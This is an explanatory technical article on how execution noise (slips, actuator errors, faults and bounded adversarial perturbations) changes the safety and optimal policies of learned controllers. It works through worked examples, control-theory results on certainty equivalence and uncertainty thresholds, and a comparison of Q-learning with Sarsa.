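# How execution noise changes what we conclude about the safety of learned controllers

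## What is execution noise, and how can a small slip change which behaviour is safe?

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what it does next, such as how fast a wheel turns, how long a thruster burns, or where a robot's finger moves. Engineers increasingly build controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, mostly in simulation. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* that most of this research still uses simulators with deterministic dynamics, where every action happens exactly as issued. On physical machines, actions can differ from the commands because wheels slide on sand, motors lose torque, thrusters point slightly off axis, or an attacker deliberately interferes.

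Execution noise is any random difference between the action a controller issues and the action that takes effect. It matters for safety because a manoeuvre that is harmless when executed exactly can be dangerous with a slight error, and a test without noise would not reveal the danger.

### From a command to its effect

The usual mathematical model of a controller at work is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states s (such as the machine's position and speed), a set of actions a, the probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the machine got there. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum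 of rewards over time, usually with later rewards weighted less.

Safety can enter this model as a penalty in the reward. The alternative is a constrained MDP, which *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) credits to Altman's 1999 work. A constrained MDP tracks safety costs separately from the reward. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the goal as maximizing the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold d. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, it can still allow some failures. If a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost of an episode is the probability of a fall, so d = 0.05 tolerates a fall in one episode out of twenty on average.

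Neither definition separates choosing an action from carrying it out. Researchers have added this separation several times, under different names. *FICO* (2025), a paper on routing many robots at once, models an actuator as a function that takes the planned movement and the current state and returns the movement that occurs. An ideal actuator returns the planned movement unchanged. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (2024) distinguishes an agent's decision-making skill from its execution skill, and considers an observer who sees what the agent did but not what it was aiming at. Such an observer cannot tell from one bad outcome whether the decision or the execution was at fault.

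The commanded action is the one the policy issues; the executed action is the one that takes effect in the environment. A noise kernel N(a'|s,a) connects them. It gives the probability that a' happens when the policy commands a in state s. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite Reliability Representations*, call essentially the same object an action-execution channel, and show how it changes the transition model:

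P'(s'|s,a) = Σ N(a'|s,a) P(s'|s,a'), summing over every possible a'.

To find out where a command leads, we look up where each action that might be executed leads, weight each result by that action's probability, and add them up. Rewards and safety costs are averaged in the same way when they depend on the executed action. For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral.

In a standard classroom example, the grid world in *Optimal Policies* (Wollowski, 2020), a move goes as planned 80% of the time and veers left or right 10% of the time each. From the bottom-left corner, "up" leads to a cell worth 0.762, a veer to the left hits the wall and leaves the agent in its current cell, worth 0.705, and a veer to the right leads to a cell worth 0.655. The command "up" is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.762 + 0.1 × 0.705 + 0.1 × 0.655 = 0.7456, and the command "right" is worth 0.6707. If the cell values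 stay the same, the noise reduces the difference between the two commands from 0.107 to 0.075.

Noise makes different commands more alike in the actions they produce. Yoon and Kim quantify this for the case of two actions, where each turns into the other with probability p. The statistical distance between what the two commands produce is then 1 − 2p, which falls to zero at p = 0.5, where it makes no difference which command the controller issues. Yoon and Kim also caution that the gap in value between two commands need not shrink steadily in every problem, because noise also alters the transitions and rewards that the values depend on.

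P' is itself an ordinary transition model, so execution noise becomes part of the dynamics (the transformed MDP "absorbs" it, in Bordne and Biedenkapp's word) and every standard planning method works on the result. Sensor noise is harder to handle because the policy acts on a false reading of the state. The Markov property no longer holds, and the controller faces a partially observable problem in which it has to estimate the true state.

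The same formula also means that a policy's safety depends on the noise level, because changing N changes P' and therefore the probability of an accident.

The absorption works only if the kernel depends solely on the current state and command. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study a broader model in which the executed action may depend on the entire policy. One of their examples is a human supervisor who inspects a policy's neural network and lets it proceed only if satisfied. In this model, no single P' works for all policies. Whether a learning algorithm responds to the modification depends on the algorithm, as a later section discusses.

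### Slips, actuator noise, faults and attacks

In a slip, some other action replaces the commanded one with probability p. Wollowski's grid is a slip model with p = 0.2. The physical case that gives it its name is a wheel on loose ground. NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars carries out most of its driving in short arcs, and Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, explain that these run open-loop: the wheels turn by the amount that would suffice on ideal flat ground, and the step ends there, wherever the rover has got to. On the mission's 1,789th Martian day the right wheels were in sand and the left wheels on firmer terrain. Wheel slip reached 78.3%, the rover's heading swung past its limit, and the onboard protection software stopped the drive. (Slip in this engineering sense is the share of wheel travel that produces no progress,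 not a probability. The textbook slip is a crude model of it.)

Actuator noise suits continuous actions such as torques and thrusts. The simplest version, which Bordne and Biedenkapp use in their simulated walking robots, adds a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to every command. Shrivastava and Oguri (2026), in *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors*, describe executed spacecraft burns as having pointing and magnitude errors that both grow with the size of the burn, and call a purely additive model an oversimplification. The Gates model, a common description of thruster error, includes both kinds of error. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026) gives the variance of the model's magnitude error for a command u as σ₁² + σ₂²‖u‖², a fixed term plus a term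 proportional to the square of the thrust.

Under the model in which error grows with the command, a controller can improve its accuracy by acting gently. This doesn't work under the fixed-σ model, where a gentle command is as inaccurate as a forceful one.

Some descriptions of noise give a range of possible outcomes without assigning probabilities to them. For example, *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* uses formal logic to describe a robot that, when told to advance by x, moves some distance between x − b and x + b. Bounds like this are well suited to worst-case planning.

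Unlike slips and actuator noise, a bias or fault persists. For example, the motor that turned the right-front wheel of NASA's Spirit rover stopped on the 779th Martian day of a mission originally planned for 90 days, according to JPL's *NASA's long-lived Mars rovers demand lots of care as they age*. From then on, every command to that wheel had the same wrong result. The rover continued by driving backwards and dragging the failed wheel. It was driving this way in April 2009 when it broke through a crust and got stuck in soft sand, according to JPL's *No Wheel Stall in Diagnostic Drive* (2009).

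Faults can be partial. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) injects six kinds of fault into the commands of a 16-joint robot hand: a locked joint, a joint with a reduced range, intermittently dropped commands, delayed commands, a reduced gain (only a fraction of each commanded change gets through) and a bias (a fixed offset on every target position). *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) models a weakened motor on a four-legged robot by scaling one joint's torque from a random moment until the end of the episode. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) jams an aileron or a rudder at a fixed angle.

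The formula for P' fails when a fault persists, because the kernel then depends on whether the fault has struck, and the state may not include that. Deng and colleagues therefore treat their problem as partially observable: the hand's controller has to infer the fault from the mismatch between its commands and the joints' movements. The other remedy is to enlarge the state, as Shrivastava and Oguri do for missed thrust events, which are outages in which a planned burn does not happen. They add a "mode" variable that jumps at random between working and not working. NASA's Dawn probe had more than fifteen such outages.

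An adversarial action perturbation is a change to the executed action, chosen by a person or an optimizing program to do the most harm within a fixed budget α. The budget is essential to the definition because an adversary without one could replace every command, and no policy would be safe. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, includes a similar physical scene in which one robot arm tries to open a door while a second arm gets in its way. The second arm acts on the workspace rather than the command signal, and the collection classifies it as a change to the environment. The effect on the first arm is much the same, since its actual motion differs from the motion it commanded.

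### Ten steps beside a cliff

In a simple example, an agent has to make ten forward moves along a corridor with a cliff along one side. Each move independently has probability p of becoming a single step towards the cliff instead.

Suppose first that the agent walks in the row next to the edge, where any slip makes it fall. It survives each move with probability 1 − p and all ten with probability (1 − p)^10, so the route fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. More generally, the chance of a violation is one minus the product of the chances of surviving each step. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses this rule in a form where a wrong action lowers the chance of surviving only the step at which it is taken.

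Now suppose the agent walks one row further out. A slip puts it in the edge row, still alive, and it can command a step back. That step may slip too, and then it falls. Let q be the probability that the agent eventually completes one forward move without falling. Either the move works at once, with probability 1 − p, or the agent slips, recovers with probability 1 − p, and is back where it started:

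q = (1 − p) + p(1 − p)q, which gives q = (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − p)).

The outer route fails with probability 1 − q^10.

| Slip probability p | Edge row: episodes with a fall | Outer row: episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 65.1% | 10.5% |

For small p, the edge route fails with probability about 10p and the outer route with probability about 10p², because the agent dies on the outer route only if it slips twice in a row. One row of margin therefore raises the power of p in the failure rate from one to two, so the outer route's advantage grows as p shrinks, from about sixfold at p = 0.1 to nearly a hundredfold at p = 0.01.

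In the first line of the table, where there are no slips, neither route ever fails, so no number of noise-free trials can show a tester which is safer. The edge route does earn more reward in these trials, because going to the outer row and back takes the agent two extra steps.

Are two steps worth paying? Let each step cost 1 and a fall cost C, and treat the two sidesteps as safe. The edge route costs 10 plus C times its probability of a fall. The outer route costs 12 plus C times its own, much smaller, probability. The detour is better when

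C × (edge failure probability − outer failure probability) > 2.

The detour becomes the better route once p exceeds about 0.2% with C = 100, or about 2.3% with C = 10. (If we ignore falls from the outer row, the condition becomes p > 1 − (1 − 2/C)^(1/10), which gives 0.2% and 2.2%.) The threshold is roughly 0.2/C, so if a fall is as bad as a hundred wasted steps, about one slip in five hundred moves is enough to change which route is best. With C = 10, the detour stops being better once p passes about a third, because by then the agent probably falls on either route.

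A constrained MDP gives a different threshold because it limits how often falls occur instead of penalising them in the reward. With a limit of one fall in twenty episodes, the shorter edge route is permissible up to a slip probability of about 0.5%, and the longer outer route up to about 6.9%. Between those values, only the outer route satisfies the constraint, however much reward the edge route earns.

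Curiosity's drivers faced a similar choice in 2023, on a 23-degree slope of slippery sand and wheel-size rocks. On one attempt the rover slipped, veered off its route and drove a wheel up onto a rock, as JPL's *Curiosity's Navcams View Its Wheels* (2023) shows. After half a dozen troubled drives, the planners chose a detour to gentler ground some 150 metres away, which added a few weeks, according to JPL's *NASA's Curiosity Rover Faces Its Toughest Climb Yet on Mars* (2023). The corridor has no equivalent of the rover's software, which halts it whenever the wheels slip too much or a rock lifts one too high. The rover was therefore never in danger. A failure meant losing a day's driving rather than the rover, so C was small, and the detour looked worthwhile only after repeated failures.

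### What the corridor leaves out

The corridor is simpler than any real machine, and some of its simplifications affect the results. The agent always knows exactly where it is. Every slip goes towards the cliff, whereas in Wollowski's grid half of them would go the other way. The comparison also ignores the time the agent loses recovering from slips. Counting two steps for each recovered slip leaves the threshold for C = 100 at about 0.2% but raises the one for C = 10 from 2.3% to about 3.2%.

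How falls are scored matters more. In the calculation above, C is added to the penalty for all ten moves, even if the agent falls on its third. Many simulated tasks instead end the episode at a fall, so falling early avoids the penalties for the remaining moves. With C = 10 and p = 0.1, the average total penalty would be about 13.0 for the edge route and about 14.5 for the outer route. A learner that correctly minimised this average would therefore take the edge route and fall in about two episodes out of three. This problem comes from the scoring, and modelling the noise correctly does not fix it.

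The strongest assumption is that slips are independent of one another. In the next table, the average rate stays at roughly one slip in ten moves, and only the pattern of slips changes.

| Pattern of slips | Edge row: episodes with a fall | Outer row: episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, p = 0.1 on every move | 65.1% | 10.5% |
| Lasting fault in one episode out of ten, affecting every move | 10% | 10% |
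| Adversary who may cause one slip per episode | 100% | 0% |

The extra row between the agent and the cliff doesn't help if a fault turns every command into a step towards the cliff, because the agent falls one move later. The row fully protects against an adversary that can cause only one slip, though a second slip straight after the first would make the agent fall. A report that a controller "tolerates 10% action noise" could describe any of these cases. Gradual wear may resemble the lasting fault more than the independent slips. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes joints that keep moving for a long time with less torque, slower response or only intermittent effect.

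### Noise in training, in testing and in deployment

A learned controller is subject to three noise levels, which can differ. Training noise disturbs the actions while the policy is learning. Testing noise is what the evaluator adds when measuring the finished policy, and it may be zero. Deployment noise comes from the hardware and the terrain, and nobody chooses it. An agent that learns the corridor without slips will take the shorter edge route and pass a slip-free test perfectly, but on hardware with p = 0.05 it falls in 40.1% of episodes.

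Published experiments differ in when they add noise, and this affects what their results mean. Gu and colleagues use two protocols, one that disturbs the agent in both training and testing and another that disturbs it only in testing, so that the policy has not trained with the noise. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) follows the first design. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 to every action in both training and evaluation, because its test tasks would otherwise be deterministic and leave no risk for the policy to avoid. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses a harder test, checking whether a policy stays safe under stronger action noise than it met in training.

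The meaning of "robustness" also depends on the stage. Bordne and Biedenkapp use "learning robustness" to mean an algorithm's ability to learn a task from noisy experience, and they distinguish it from a finished controller's ability to stay safe when something disturbs it. A method can be good at one and poor at the other. When a controller learns on the real machine, its safety during training is also a separate matter from its safety afterwards. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* requires safety in every training episode, on the grounds that poor performance during learning is tolerable but harm is not.

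### Caution and violation rate

Caution means giving up reward or speed to keep a larger margin from failure. It is a property of behaviour, visible in the route an agent takes even without noise. A violation rate is the share of episodes or time steps in which the agent breaks a safety constraint. It is an outcome, and it depends on the noise as much as on the behaviour. A violation rate should always be reported with its unit, because the same falls give different rates per episode and per time step. At p = 0.05, the edge walker breaks its constraint in 40.1% of episodes and on 5% of time steps.

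*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes a related distinction for deterministic systems between the safe set, which contains the states that satisfy the constraints now, and the feasible set, which contains the states from which the policy will keep satisfying them. The edge row is always in the safe set, but it is in the feasible set only when there are no slips. Strictly speaking, slips also exclude the outer row from the feasible set, because two in succession are always possible. With noise, feasibility becomes a question of how probable a violation is, and keeping a margin is one way to reduce that probability.

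Neither quantity can replace the other. *Viability of Future Actions* distinguishes both from the return, which may stay high under noise even when the agent violates the safety constraints. In the corridor, an agent on the outer row at p = 0.1 falls in 10.5% of episodes, and an agent on the edge at p = 0.01 falls in 9.6%. An evaluator who saw only those two percentages would judge the agent on the edge to be slightly safer.

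## Does noise make the best policy more cautious?

It depends on the problem. In the corridor, even a small slip probability made the longer, safer route the best one. In some other problems the best policy is the same at every noise level, and in others it becomes bolder as the noise grows. The best policy here is the one a planner would compute if it knew the noise exactly, so these differences come from the problems and not from any learning algorithm.

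### A grid where caution has a price

Wollowski's grid is a standard example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It has four columns and three rows, with a wall in the second cell of the middle row. The top-right cell is an exit worth +1, and the cell just below it is an exit worth −1. The agent starts at the bottom left, and as before, its moves slip to each side 10% of the time. Every step carries a small penalty, called the cost of living.

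Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, and the lecture slides *Complex decisions* list how the best policy changes with that cost.

| Cost per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 0.022 | Never risks the bad exit |
| About 0.027 to 0.048 | Takes the long way round from the bottom-right cells, but accepts a 10% risk on each move made beside the bad exit |
| About 0.085 to 0.43 | Takes the shortest route to the good exit, even past the bad one |
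| Above about 1.63 | Heads for the nearest exit from almost every cell, even if it is the bad one |

Under the policy in the first row, an agent in the cell beside the bad exit drives into the wall on the opposite side. Four times out of five it stays where it is, and otherwise a slip carries it up or down, out of danger. Getting away takes five attempts on average, which is fine when the penalty for taking longer is close to zero.

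A hint in the textbook's *Exercise 17.7* explains the pattern: the value of any fixed policy changes linearly with the cost of living. For a policy that always reaches an exit in the end,

value = P(good exit) − P(bad exit) − (cost per step) × (expected number of steps).

When there is no penalty per step, a policy's expected return depends only on where it exits. As the penalty grows, a policy that finishes sooner can become better than one that finishes more safely. The best policy changes at the penalty where their expected returns are equal.

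The noise is the same in every row of the table, though, so the table shows only what the agent gives up by being cautious. To see the effect of noise, we can fix the penalty per move at 0.04 and solve the grid for other slip probabilities, always splitting the slips evenly between the two sides. More noise then makes the best policy more cautious, in two stages. The most informative cell is the third one in the bottom row, where the good exit is three moves away past the bad exit, or seven moves away round the other side of the wall. From there, the agent takes the short way when the total slip probability is below about 17.5% and the long way when it is above. Beyond about 26%, an agent beside the bad exit also starts driving into the wall.

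The textbook's noise level of 20% is only just above the first threshold. In *MDP*, Hahsler computes the values of the two commands from that cell as 0.651 for the long way and 0.633 for the short one. From the starting cell, however, both routes take five moves, so even a little noise makes the one further from the bad exit better.

### Noise that leaves the best policy unchanged

Many controllers have no exit to reach, and instead hold a machine near a set point, such as a drone at a fixed height. Let x be the distance from the set point and u the commanded action, with

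x' = ax + bu + w.

Here a is the factor by which the error grows or shrinks on its own, b is the strength of the action, and w is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance σ_w², independent from step to step. Actuator noise with a fixed standard deviation σ fits this model because, if the executed action is u plus noise, w is b times that noise.

Suppose each step costs qx² + ru², and the controller weights each later step by a further factor β. We can guess that the lowest expected total cost starting from x has the form Px² + d. The best action then minimises

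qx² + ru² + β E[P(ax + bu + w)² + d].

Since w has mean zero, the expectation equals P(ax + bu)² + Pσ_w² + d. The variance stands in a term of its own, which no choice of u can change. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −Fx, with F = βabP / (r + βb²P).

Substituting this action into the cost confirms the guess, with P = q + βa²Pr / (r + βb²P) and d = βPσ_w² / (1 − β). The noise affects d, the cost that remains even at the set point, but it doesn't affect P or the feedback gain F.

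QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online lesson, checks this numerically with a = 0.9, b = q = r = 1 and β = 0.95. The gain stays at about 0.52 as the standard deviation of the noise increases from 0 to 3, while d rises with the variance.

Economists call the result certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon published a version of it in 1956. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions the best first action is the one a planner would choose after replacing every uncertain quantity with its mean. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, point out that the decision maker would still prefer less noise, but doesn't act differently when there is more of it.

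With a squared-error cost, noise doesn't change which action is best. If an action would bring the error to y, noise raises the expected cost from y² to y² + σ_w². This increase is the same for every y, so aiming somewhere else cannot reduce it. Next to a cliff, however, the harm from noise depends on where the agent stands.

More noise can make a policy much less safe even if the policy doesn't change. Suppose the controller halves the error at every step, so that a − bF = 0.5, and that errors beyond 0.5 in either direction count as violations. The long-run variance v of the error satisfies v = 0.25v + σ_w², which gives v = σ_w²/0.75. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.115, and violations occur in about 0.0015% of time steps. Doubling the noise to 0.2 quadruples the average squared error, but it raises the violation rate about two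 thousandfold, to about 3% of time steps.

A designer who minimised violations instead of squared error could make the controller somewhat safer by having it act more forcefully. Cancelling the whole error at each step, rather than half of it, would reduce the violation rate from 3% to about 1.2%.

### Noise that grows with the action

A simple model of errors that grow with the command, like those of spacecraft burns, makes the executed action u(1 + η), where η has mean zero and variance σ². With no other disturbance and no cost on the action itself, the expected squared error after one step is

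E[x'²] = (ax + bu)² + b²σ²u².

The first term disappears if the controller commands the full correction, −ax/b. The second grows with the square of the command. The sum is smallest at

u = −ax / (b(1 + σ²)),

so the gain is a/(b(1 + σ²)). With σ = 0.5, the controller commands 80% of the full correction. The expected squared error left over is x² times a²σ²/(1 + σ²). Since this is again a multiple of x², the same rule is best at every step of a longer problem.

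Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, reached this conclusion for economic policy whose effects are uncertain. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, retells the argument with a central bank setting an interest rate r to offset a shock x. If the rate's effect has mean k and variance σ_k², the best response is r = x / (k + σ_k²/k), which is the formula above in other symbols. Uncertainty about other influences on the economy drops out of the formula, as w did. *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999), a Bank of England working paper, finds the same two results in a five-equation model of the British economy.

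Barlevy notes that economists have come to treat this gradual response as synonymous with caution. In an unstable system that is a mistake, because the error grows while the controller holds back. One example is a system with a = 2, b = 1 and σ = 0.5, Gaussian noise, a current error of 0.3 and a limit of 0.5 on either side.

| Share of the full correction commanded | Average next error | Chance of being outside the limit at the next step |
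|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 9.6% |
| 80% (the best gain for squared error) | 0.12 | 6.2% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 9.1% |
| 25% | 0.45 | 25% |
| 0% | 0.60 | 100% |

Reducing the command a little helps because larger commands bring more noise, but reducing it much further is dangerous. Even the best reduction leaves the machine closer to the limit on average than a perfect actuator would, because without noise the full correction would bring the error to exactly zero.

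If the noise is strong enough, no gain works. The expected squared error shrinks from step to step only if

a²σ² / (1 + σ²) < 1.

A system that is stable without control (a between −1 and 1) always meets this condition. An unstable one meets it only when σ² is below 1/(a² − 1), which limits σ to about 2.2 for a = 1.1 and about 0.58 for a = 2. Above this limit, the expected total cost is infinite under every policy, unless the controller discounts future costs steeply enough.

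Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, proved that for a scalar system with uncertain parameters, the infinite-horizon problem has no solution beyond a calculable level of uncertainty. Ku and Athans (1977), in *Further results on the uncertainty threshold principle*, extended the analysis to a multivariable problem. The threshold applies to the average squared error. Even when most runs settle down, rare runs with very large errors, which matter most for a safety case, can make that average grow without bound.

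### Noise that calls for stronger action

Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, considers three places where noise can enter a linear model with quadratic costs. Noise added to the state leaves the first action unchanged, and noise in the effect of the action weakens it. Noise in *a*, the factor by which the error carries over from one step to the next, makes the best response stronger.

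This happens because the disturbance is then proportional to the error. If a varies with variance σ_a², the expected square of an uncorrected error x is (a² + σ_a²)x² one step later, so correcting the error now also reduces later randomness. The effect requires a penalty on actions, because without one the controller would already be cancelling as much of the error as it could.

Noise in the effect of the action can also strengthen the best response instead of weakening it. This happens in Shupp's model of wage and price controls, which has a cost term that multiplies the state by the action, for plausible values of that term.

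Planning for the worst case can have a similar effect. Suppose that, instead of chance, an opponent chooses the disturbance. It can add σ_w·v to the next state, but pays a penalty of θv² for doing so. If the controller's action would have brought the error to y, the opponent's best choice raises the future cost from Py² to

Py² / (1 − Pσ_w²/θ),

provided that θ is larger than Pσ_w². The controller now has to give more weight to the next error, and when actions are costly it responds with a larger gain. The noise level σ_w has come back into the policy. Hansen and Sargent make the same point in general form: when a decision maker wants good results even if the model is somewhat wrong, the decision rule depends on the volatility that certainty equivalence had removed from it.

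Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, found that worst-case policies in a two-equation model of the US economy were more aggressive than ordinary optimal ones in most but not all cases. Several other early studies agreed. Barlevy argues that these findings don't contradict Brainard's, although they seemed to. Worst-case planning also leads to a weaker response in Brainard's problem, and both methods lead to a stronger one in some other problems. In Barlevy's account, the direction depends on whether acting too much or too little does more damage in the given environment. That seems right, and the formulas above support it, since noise that grows with the action penalises large actions and noise that grows with the error penalises leaving the error uncorrected.

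### When every step is dangerous

In the corridor, the extra steps of the detour carried almost no risk. If every step is risky, a longer route also exposes the controller to risk for longer.

Suppose a ten-step route and a fifteen-step route both carry a 2% chance of an accident at each step. The short route fails in 18.3% of episodes and the long one in 26.1%. If noise doubles the risk per step to 4%, the failure rates rise to 33.5% and 45.8%, so the gap widens from about 8 percentage points to about 12. The long route could make up for its length by being safer at each step, but to match the short route at 2%, its risk per step would have to be about a third lower, at roughly 1.34%. Even at 1.5%, it fails in 20.3% of episodes.

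The same effect can change which goal an agent pursues. Gao observes that a discount factor of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of not reaching the next state. Conversely, a constant risk of a fatal accident works like discounting, so noise that raises this risk makes the best policy more short-sighted. Consider an agent that can collect a reward of 10 after ten steps or a reward of 6 after three. With a 1% risk per step, the expected rewards are 9.04 and 5.82, so the distant reward is better. With a 10% risk, they are 3.49 and 4.37, so the near reward is better. The agent then gives up the larger reward and fails in 27% of episodes instead of 65%, but it is safer because its trip is shorter, not because it keeps a larger margin.

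### What makes noise produce caution

When the noise is small and the loss L is smooth, aiming at y gives an expected loss of approximately L(y) + ½σ²L''(y), where L'' is the curvature of L. Moving the aim changes the loss added by the noise only if the curvature varies with y. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so noise leaves the best aim unchanged, which is certainty equivalence again. If the loss bends upward more sharply on one side, the best aim moves towards the other. Economists call this effect precautionary saving. Hansen and Sargent note that departing from the quadratic model gives people an additional reason to save.

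A boundary on one side is an extreme case of asymmetric loss. Let the loss be y², plus 100 if y exceeds 0.5. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best aim is almost exactly 0, since the boundary is five standard deviations away. At 0.2, the best aim moves to about −0.20. This adds 0.04 to the expected squared error and cuts the chance of crossing the boundary from 0.62% to about 0.02%. With a second boundary at −0.5 carrying the same penalty, the best aim would stay at 0 at both noise levels, because moving away from one boundary means moving toward the other. The violation rate would rise with the noise, and shifting the aim would not reduce it.

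When a loss has more than one good outcome, noise can also make the best policy delay choosing between them. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* describes a controller that must steer through one of several openings at a fixed future time. Without noise, the best controller heads for one opening from the start, but with noise it makes smaller movements and stays between the openings until little time remains, because chance may still carry it towards either side.

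A margin is also useful only if the machine can recover before it uses the margin up. In an uncontrolled system whose error doubles at every step, an error of 0.1 passes a limit of 0.5 on the third step and a limit of 1.0 on the fourth, so doubling the margin gives the machine only one more step to correct the error. As in the corridor, that helps against independent slips but not against a lasting fault. The same margin would help far more in a system whose error fades on its own.

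Finally, the best policy takes the detour only if the penalty for the extra steps is small enough. From the third cell of the grid's bottom row, the long way takes four extra moves, which add a penalty of 0.16 (0.04 each) before any slips. At the textbook's noise level, the detour is only just worthwhile. If the penalty is 0.1 per step, with the same noise and the same bad exit, the best policy goes straight past the exit.

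## Which learning algorithms take the noise into account?

Some learning algorithms account for execution noise automatically, while others ignore it even after long training in a noisy environment. Q-learning, one of the most widely used, can do either, depending on whether the programmer records the commanded action or the executed one.

The planner in the previous section knew the noise exactly, but a learner has to pick it up from experience. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a mouse that stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing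 left finds it with probability 0.30.

Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse goes in its chosen direction only a quarter of the time. The two probabilities swap, and left becomes the better choice. A mouse that is still learning will find this out after enough trials. A mouse whose policy was fixed beforehand keeps choosing right and gets the cheese 30% of the time. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning between the training process, which adapts to how actions affect the world, and the finished policy, which generally does not. Any allowance for noise therefore has to come from training.

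### Two routes along the same cliff

Q-learning and Sarsa both learn a table of values Q(s,a), which estimate the return from taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes a in s, receives a reward r and arrives in s'. Each algorithm then moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards a new estimate:

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a)]

Sarsa: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ Q(s',a_next) − Q(s,a)]

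Here η is the step size and γ is the discount factor (β in the previous section). max Q(s',·) is the value of the best action in s', whether or not the agent takes it, and Q(s',a_next) is the value of the action the agent takes next. Sarsa is named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action.

The two differ only when the agent sometimes takes an action other than the best one, which a learning agent must do to explore. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest value.

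In *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018) compare the algorithms on a grid with a cliff along the bottom edge between the start and the goal. Every step has a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and ε is 0.1. The grid is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the agent's exploration.

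Q-learning learns the shortest route, right along the edge of the cliff. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. While exploration continues, Q-learning earns less reward per episode than Sarsa because it keeps falling off. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and four possible moves, an agent on the edge steps off with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025 per move. The cliff is ten cells long, so about a quarter of the attempts along the edge end in a fall.

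We can see the reason in a single update. Suppose the agent is about to enter an edge cell from which the goal is ten steps away. The best action there is worth −10, going up or back is worth −12, and stepping off is worth −113 (the fall, then thirteen steps from the start). Q-learning uses the −10. Sarsa uses whichever action comes next, which on average is worth

0.925 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−12) + 0.025 × (−113) ≈ −12.7.

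Sarsa adds a penalty of about 2.7 for each edge cell, or about 27 for the whole cliff. Moving one row further from the cliff takes only two extra steps.

Sarsa's caution is therefore a response to its own exploration. Sutton and Barto note that if ε falls gradually to zero, both algorithms converge to the optimal policy, the route along the edge. By a rough calculation, the edge becomes the better route once ε is below about 0.75%. At that rate the agent steps towards the cliff on about 0.19% of its moves, close to the 0.2% threshold for the corridor with C = 100.

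As in the corridor, a test without noise favours the shorter route, so Q-learning would score higher if the tester set ε to zero after training. If the tester then ran both policies on a machine whose wheels slip, Sarsa's margin would help, but only because its exploration during training happened to resemble the slips.

A variant called Expected Sarsa replaces Q(s',a_next) with its average over the actions the policy might take. It keeps Sarsa's advantage on the cliff. If it instead averages over a policy that always picks the best action, while the agent keeps exploring, it becomes exactly Q-learning. Sutton and Barto reproduce these results from van Seijen and colleagues (2009), who also noticed that Q-learning starts with routes further from the cliff and moves closer to the edge as it improves them. A better estimate of the optimal policy can therefore mean more falls during training.

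### When something other than the agent changes the action

In the cliff example, the agent chose its own random moves. When a slip, a fault or a supervisor changes the action, "the action the agent takes next" could mean the commanded action or the executed one, so there are two versions of Sarsa, one for each meaning.

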